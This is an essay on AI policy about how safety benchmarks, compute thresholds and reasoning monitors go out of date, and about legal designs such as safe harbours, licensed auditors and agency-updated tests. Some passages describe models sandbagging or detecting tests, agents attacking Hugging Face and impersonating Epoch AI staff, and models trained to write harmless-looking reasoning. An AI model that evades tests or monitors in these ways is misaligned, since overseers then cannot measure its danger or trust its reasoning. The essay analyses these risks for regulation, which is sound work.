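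These faults would matter a great deal if a law relied on the benchmark. The audit implies that about 82 problems are faulty. If their checks rejected every correct solution, a flawless programmer could score at most 83.6% on the full set. A rule that required extra safeguards above 85% would then never apply to a model that solved the problems without memorised answers, however capable it was, but it might apply to a weaker model that had memorised the answers the faulty checks accept. A law that named this benchmark in 2024 would still require developers to report a score that OpenAI no longer considers a useful measure of coding ability.

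Even a well-designed test can give the wrong result if the model detects that it is being tested. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that a company or a deceptive model could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 2% of ordinary conversations, but recognises 90% of test conversations and behaves safely in those. The test would then find dangerous behaviour in only 0.2% of conversations, and the model would meet a legal limit of 0.5%. Adding more test conversations of the same kind would make the 0.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the true rate of 2%.

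Recent incidents suggest that models pay attention to how people test them. According to METR's investigation in August 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their test was scored. In October, agents in another company's alignment evaluation probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, although they reached no private data. A testing procedure from 2024 would probably have focused more on a model's answers than on whether the test itself was safe to run. A developer that followed it today could meet its legal duty while putting outsiders at risk.

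### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of deception or dangerous plans. This monitoring can reveal why a model did something, which a test score cannot, but it works only if the text is readable and reflects what drives the model's behaviour. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is harder to monitor.

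Experts also disagree about how ready the method is for use in regulation. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use, and a second rater independently checked seven of them. They disagreed on two, including the monitoring of written reasoning, which the second rater judged one step less ready than Ansari did.

A law that required this monitoring in 2025 would now make developers keep reading text that may reveal less than it did. Staff could complete every review and still miss the danger, so the monitoring would increasingly become a compliance expense. But the law might also have given developers a reason to avoid designs that make a model's reasoning unreadable, which could preserve the condition the method depends on. It would backfire if developers complied by training models to write harmless-looking reasoning, which would be easier to approve but less informative.

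### Practices that have lasted longer

Fixed compute totals, named test sets, pass marks and specific monitoring methods have gone out of date quickly. Each relies on a relationship between something easy to measure and a danger, and that relationship changes as developers find new methods. Incident reporting, security and whistleblower protection have lasted better because they apply to an event, an asset or a person, and make sense whatever the latest model can do.

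**Incident reporting** rules that cover serious incidents in general can apply to events that nobody foresaw. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as the first reported case of an autonomous AI agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation. A test written in 2024 could easily have missed the possibility that hundreds of agents would cooperate in such an attack. The definition of an incident can still be too narrow or unclear, as the RubyGems case showed, but officials can correct it without finding a new way to measure AI, and each report gives them evidence of what the definition should include.

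Security has become more valuable as models have improved. The 2023 US order asked developers how they protected their model weights, and the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models. Both duties would make as much sense for a model trained with 10^24 operations as for one trained with 10^26, if the two were equally dangerous. Specific controls go out of date, as NIST's password rules did, but the duty to protect weights from theft remains relevant at least until the developer publishes them or others can easily build an equivalent model.

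Whistleblower protection matters more when outsiders find it harder to measure a model. Anthropic gave METR access to unreleased results and staff but had the right to censor confidential information, and according to METR, it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a real danger. But the public must rely on METR's judgement, and an employee may be the only person able to say that a published account is misleading. SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. Whistleblower protection needs no threshold or test score, but it helps only if staff know about the danger and trust the law enough to speak.

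Duties to assign responsibility within a company should also last, because they don't depend on a particular measure of AI ability. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code asks developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that the system works. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. But these duties can produce only paperwork, since a company can fill in an organisation chart without giving anyone the authority to stop a release.

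There is also little evidence yet of how much harm any of these practices has prevented. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, and whistleblowers can reveal only what someone inside the company has noticed. A regulator that wants to find a dangerous ability before release still needs tests, even if it has to replace them every year or two.

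## Legal designs that fix the duty and leave the method open

If safety tests go out of date every year or two, a law that names a specific test will soon need amending. But a developer deciding whether to hire testers and build secure test facilities wants to know that the duty to test will last. Legislators can address both problems by writing the duty into statute and leaving the method to a body that can update it faster. The table lists the main designs, several of which can be combined in one law.

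| Design | What a firm can rely on | What can change | Who changes it | Where it has a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles with guidance | The duty | Advice on how to meet it | Regulator | EU rules for general-purpose models, with their Code of Practice |
| Performance standard | The result it must reach | Its own method, at any time | The firm | US car-exhaust limits |
| Capability trigger | Extra duties start only if a model shows a named ability | The test for that ability | Regulator or evaluator | Mainly companies' own safety frameworks |
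| Scheduled review | A known date for changes | The rule's details | Agency or legislature | Feasibility studies under the US exhaust law |
| Sunset clause | The rule lasts until a set date | Everything after that date | Legislature | US tax credit for wind power |
| Safe harbour | Legal protection for following the current standard | The standard | Standards body and regulator | EU harmonised standards |
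| Licensed auditors | Official recognition of the auditor | The auditor's methods | Auditors, within state criteria | California, under two laws of 2026 not yet in operation |
| Tax credit or public contract | Payment for meeting the stated terms | The terms of later credits or contracts | Legislature or purchasing agency | US defence contracts |

### Principles, results and triggers

A principle might require advanced AI systems to be "safe and secure", while a rule would specify the protocol for testing them. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) note that rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mainly with principles, closely monitoring how developers apply them, with both regulators and outside parties involved, and probably adding more rules over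 time.

Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this advice. One is that safety practices are still new, and how quickly AI tests become outdated supports this. Another, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, is weaker, because a company with a large legal department can survive a vague rule and still postpone any spending that depends on the details. A third is that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. But officials must be able to tell a good test from a poor one to do either, so the advice depends on the expert staff that Schuett and colleagues want governments to recruit urgently.

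A performance standard leaves less to an official's judgement, if someone can measure the result. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, doubt that this is possible for much of AI, because its risks have too many dimensions for a simple measure like the one for exhaust fumes. This is a good objection to a single safety score, but a weaker one to narrow requirements, such as being able to shut down, within an hour, every copy of a model that the developer runs.

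Under a capability trigger, extra duties begin only when a test shows that a model can do a specified task, such as break into a well-defended network without help. The developer knows in advance what the duties are but not when they will begin. If the required security takes a year to build, a developer that waits for the trigger may have to hold back its model for a year, so it has a reason to start early. But the developer also gains if the test finds nothing, so someone else should run or check it. An outdated test is especially harmful because it might miss the capability, and the extra duties would then never begin.

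### Reviews and expiry dates

If nobody acts, a rule with a scheduled review stays in force, even if it is a bad one, whereas a rule with a sunset clause expires and the duty ends with it.

A subsidy's expiry date can bring investment forward, as it did with the US wind credit, but a safety duty that is about to expire would probably discourage investment. If the duty had two years left, a security project that took a year to build would help a developer comply for only one year, so the developer might wait to see whether the legislature renewed the duty.

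Legislators could avoid this by putting the expiry date on the test rather than the duty. If the agency failed to renew or replace the test in time, each developer would have to choose a method and defend it to an outside evaluator. Developers would be less certain about the details but would still have to test.

### How much protection a safe harbour should give

A safe harbour protects a company that follows the current standard. The EU's presumption of conformity, for example, protects it against regulators. A safe harbour can also protect against lawsuits over harm, in which case the amount of protection affects how much the company spends on safety.

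Suppose a developer expects to pay 20 in damages over a model's lifetime, and a safeguard that the standard doesn't require would cost 4 and halve those damages. Without a safe harbour, the safeguard saves 10, so the developer buys it. If following the standard removed all liability, the safeguard would save nothing, so the developer wouldn't buy it. If following the standard reduced damages by 40%, the safeguard would still save 6, which is more than it costs. Partial protection therefore rewards developers for following the standard without removing their reason to do better. This matters most when the standard is immature, because only extra safeguards would address the dangers it misses.

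### California's licensed auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813, a law on AI auditors, on 9 September 2026. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods and, once designated, must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of them. The agency must review its criteria regularly and revise them as technology and best practice change.

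Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer later sued over harm can point to its audit, which under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This resembles the partial safe harbour, except that nobody knows how much weight courts will give the audit.

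The other law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell an AI audit covered by the law without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry.

Both laws became looser as they moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes an earlier version of that bill, which would have created a seven-member commission to write the standards and review them at least once a year. The final law has no commission and no yearly deadline. It is less likely to lock in a poor standard, because the state will not write one, but it gives developers less to rely on. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client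 for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can still hope for a job offer soon afterwards.

Under SB 813, a developer may pay its auditor at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out the most obvious conflict of interest, but an auditor that finds too many faults can still lose the next contract.

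Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that AB 1405 was "premature" because, without objective standards, a registry would lead to audits of uneven quality, according to Citizen Portal. A registry can identify auditors and allow dishonest ones to be removed, but it cannot show that their tests detect danger. However, auditors are unlikely to develop better methods if nobody hires them. The agency estimated that running an earlier version of the programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

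### Paying for safety without requiring it

Governments can also reward safety through what they buy. Winter and Bullock suggest that the US government write detailed voluntary security standards for AI developers and make them a condition of federal grants and contracts. The Defense Department already does this with its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. The government can update the terms with each new contract, and a company can rely on the terms it has signed. But a developer that earns little from the government can ignore the standards, and it may be the one with the worst security.

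Any company that owes enough tax can use a tax credit. But because the credit rewards spending, a company can claim it by relabeling ordinary work as safety research. A credit for a service with a clear invoice, such as an outside security test, would be harder to abuse than one for safety research in general. Neither a credit nor a contract can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

### Who should write the part that changes

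Winter and Bullock would focus on preparing the government before giving it much to enforce. They accept light duties on developers, such as reporting test results and protecting whistleblowers, followed by audits. They estimate that a reporting rule the US government proposed and then abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. They would put almost no limit on the government's own spending. They argue that a measure with a 95% chance of wasting its money would still be justified by the remaining chance of making the arrival of a technology as important as the industrial revolution go better.

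They argue against detailed rules on the grounds that governments predict technology badly. For example, the personal computer made a 1992 US law on home audio recording mostly obsolete almost at once. They also argue for acting quickly, because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information takes years. They report that Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its US counterpart, and they consider even the British funding far too little.

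One objection is that an agency with more power may use it too soon. Winter and Bullock answer that most of their measures supply information and staff, and they deliberately leave out wider emergency powers. The investment claim is harder to defend, because their plan gives developers few substantive duties to prepare for. A capable agency might still encourage investment, since developers would know it could write a strict rule quickly. But a legislature can cut an agency's budget more easily than it can repeal a statute, so building capacity is a weak commitment unless the funding is secure.

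In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi of Oxford ask which bodies should write technical standards. They interviewed 50 experts about standards for fairness in language models. ISO, the main international standards body, takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard, and its faster procedures allow less scrutiny. They conclude that formal bodies such as ISO should standardise settled matters, such as how a company organises its risk management, and leave detailed tests to industry groups and government AI institutes. The formal standard would describe the testing process, and these organisations would supply the tests used in it.

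The EU's experience is consistent with this, since the first standard to support the AI Act covered quality management, which is largely procedural. But faster bodies are not necessarily more independent. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. That imbalance could grow if detailed testing moved to industry groups.

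Mueller and Yoo would rely on private standards more generally. Companies, researchers and civil society would develop competing voluntary standards, and the market would choose among them. Government would police anticompetitive behaviour and punish companies that falsely claimed to follow a standard. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to a local network, so a regulator that chose early might have picked it over Wi-Fi, which won because it was faster and had a longer range.

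As with mobile phones, this success is a poor guide to AI safety, because users can tell which connection is faster but not which test is better at detecting a dangerous model. Roberts and Ziosi point out that companies usually need outside pressure to adopt a standard that mainly protects other people. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that voluntary standards could lead to a race to the bottom, but they consider the drawbacks manageable. Punishing false claims would not stop a company from honestly following a weak standard.

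Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for binding rules in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his proposal that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the authorities could block or reverse a release, as they can ground an unsafe aeroplane. In 2024 Anthropic favoured outside testing but wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today".

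Amodei justifies the change by saying that the dangers have arrived. That makes delay riskier, but it does not show that the tests are ready. Aviation regulators can rely on decades of crash investigations, and AI regulators have no comparable record. However, a law can require testing without specifying the test. Anthropic's accompanying framework would have independent evaluators examine a developer's best models and publish any disagreement with the developer's risk report. Winter and Bullock also support audits, so they disagree with Amodei mostly about whether officials should have the power to stop a release before they have the expertise to use that power well.

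### Does flexibility cost credibility?

All these proposals leave part of the rule open to later change, and one objection is that officials who can update a rule quickly can also weaken it quickly. Companies expect this, so they trust the rule less and invest less in safety.

There is good evidence that people weaken rules that are easy to change. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and successive US administrations rewrote the export rules for chips. Legislators sometimes give up flexibility to guard against this. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. An earlier draft had a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed sum to reassure startups that the law would not reach them. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly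 spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading system. The fixed sum would have given startups certainty but left the law close to obsolete.

Companies may not distrust a rule merely because its details can change. US power companies invested less in states that had repealed an earlier reform, but those states had reversed the policy itself. Medical-device approvals became faster after the US regulator published guidelines, even though it can revise them. Companies apparently value knowing what officials want now, even if that could later change.

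A regulatory commitment loses much less credibility if the method can change than if the duty can disappear. Losing the duty would put all of the investment at risk, while a change in the test threatens only spending on equipment that fits a single test. That equipment is also the spending most likely to be wasted if the test is immature.

An agency can weaken a duty without repealing it by choosing a test that every model passes. To guard against this, the statute could say when the agency must review the test, require it to publish its reasons, and allow a new test only if it detects at least as much danger as the old one. Companies would then know that the test they face in three years should be no easier to fool than the current one, even if they did not know which test it would be.

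A law that limits the direction in which an agency can change its requirements has to define that direction by the level of danger, not by the burden on companies. When NIST told organisations to stop demanding complicated passwords, it removed a requirement and improved security. A law that allowed NIST only to add requirements would have prevented that correction.

This kind of commitment fails if the agency is captured, meaning it serves the companies it regulates. A captured agency can hold every review on time, publish its reasons and still choose the evidence that favours an easy test. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. Competitors may expose a test that favours one company, but they may all prefer a test that every company will pass. Publishing the results for rejected tests would help outsiders notice if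 the agency had chosen an easy one.

A staff shortage can do similar damage without any bad intent, because an agency that cannot evaluate new tests leaves the old ones in place. Low government pay makes a shortage likely. Winter and Bullock point out that private AI salaries can be orders of magnitude higher, and they suggest a reserve of outside experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. A yearly review also needs permanent staff, and people borrowed from developers would bring their employers' interests with them.

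### A three-year example: testing for dangerous hacking ability

Suppose a statute requires developers to test each new model for dangerous hacking ability, and the best test changes twice in three years. In the first year, it is a set of hacking puzzles. In the second, evaluators get better results by letting the model attack a simulated company network. In the third, they need to test many copies working together and check whether the model can detect that it is being tested. To compare two legal designs, suppose also that each year's best test catches 80% of dangerous models, a test one year out of date catches 50%, and a test two years out of date catches 20%. These numbers are invented.

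Under the agency design, the regulator names an accepted test and replaces it when a better one appears. Under the auditor design, licensed evaluators choose their own tests, and developers choose their evaluators. The table shows the share of dangerous models caught under each design and, for comparison, under a statute that names the original puzzles.

| Design | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Average |
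|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute names the puzzles | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Agency takes 6 months to change the test | 80% | 65% | 65% | 70% |
| Agency takes 18 months | 80% | 50% | 35% | 55% |
| All auditors use the best test | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Half of developers choose auditors that keep the puzzles | 80% | 65% | 50% | 65% |

An agency that takes 18 months to adopt a new test, the length of ISO's fastest normal timetable, does little better than the fixed statute. It adopts the network test halfway through the third year, when the test is already out of date. The benefit of a flexible law therefore depends heavily on the agency's staff.

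The auditor design adapts faster but performs worse if developers shop for a lenient auditor. If a third of them do, it performs no better than the six-month agency. Under these assumptions, combining the designs works better than using either alone. If auditors can choose any test at least as good as the agency's current one, and the agency takes six months to update its test, the average is 75% even when half of developers choose auditors that do only the minimum.

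A developer can plan under either design. Suppose staff, computing power and a sealed test network cost 60 and last three years, and preparing for each test costs another 10. The developer spends 70 under the fixed statute. If the method is left open and it has to use all three tests, it spends 90, with the extra 20 going to keep up with better tests. It still knows from the start that it will need the 60, and it can wait to spend the 10 for each new test until that test appears.

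The statute could stop the agency from choosing an easier test by requiring it to try each candidate test on models that already have the dangerous ability. If the current test catches 10 of 20 such models, a replacement that catches 6 should not qualify. One that catches 11 might be better, or might have done better only by chance, so the agency would need more models or repeated trials. It would also need permission to use the models and a secure place to run them, which again takes money and staff.

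The statute also needs a rule for models released before the test changes. A model that passed the puzzles in the first year may still be in use in the third, when a better test would show that it is dangerous. Exempting models already on sale would encourage early releases, as the EU's exemption for existing systems may. The statute could instead give developers six months to retest the models they still offer. Retesting would raise their costs, but they would know about the obligation before they released a model.
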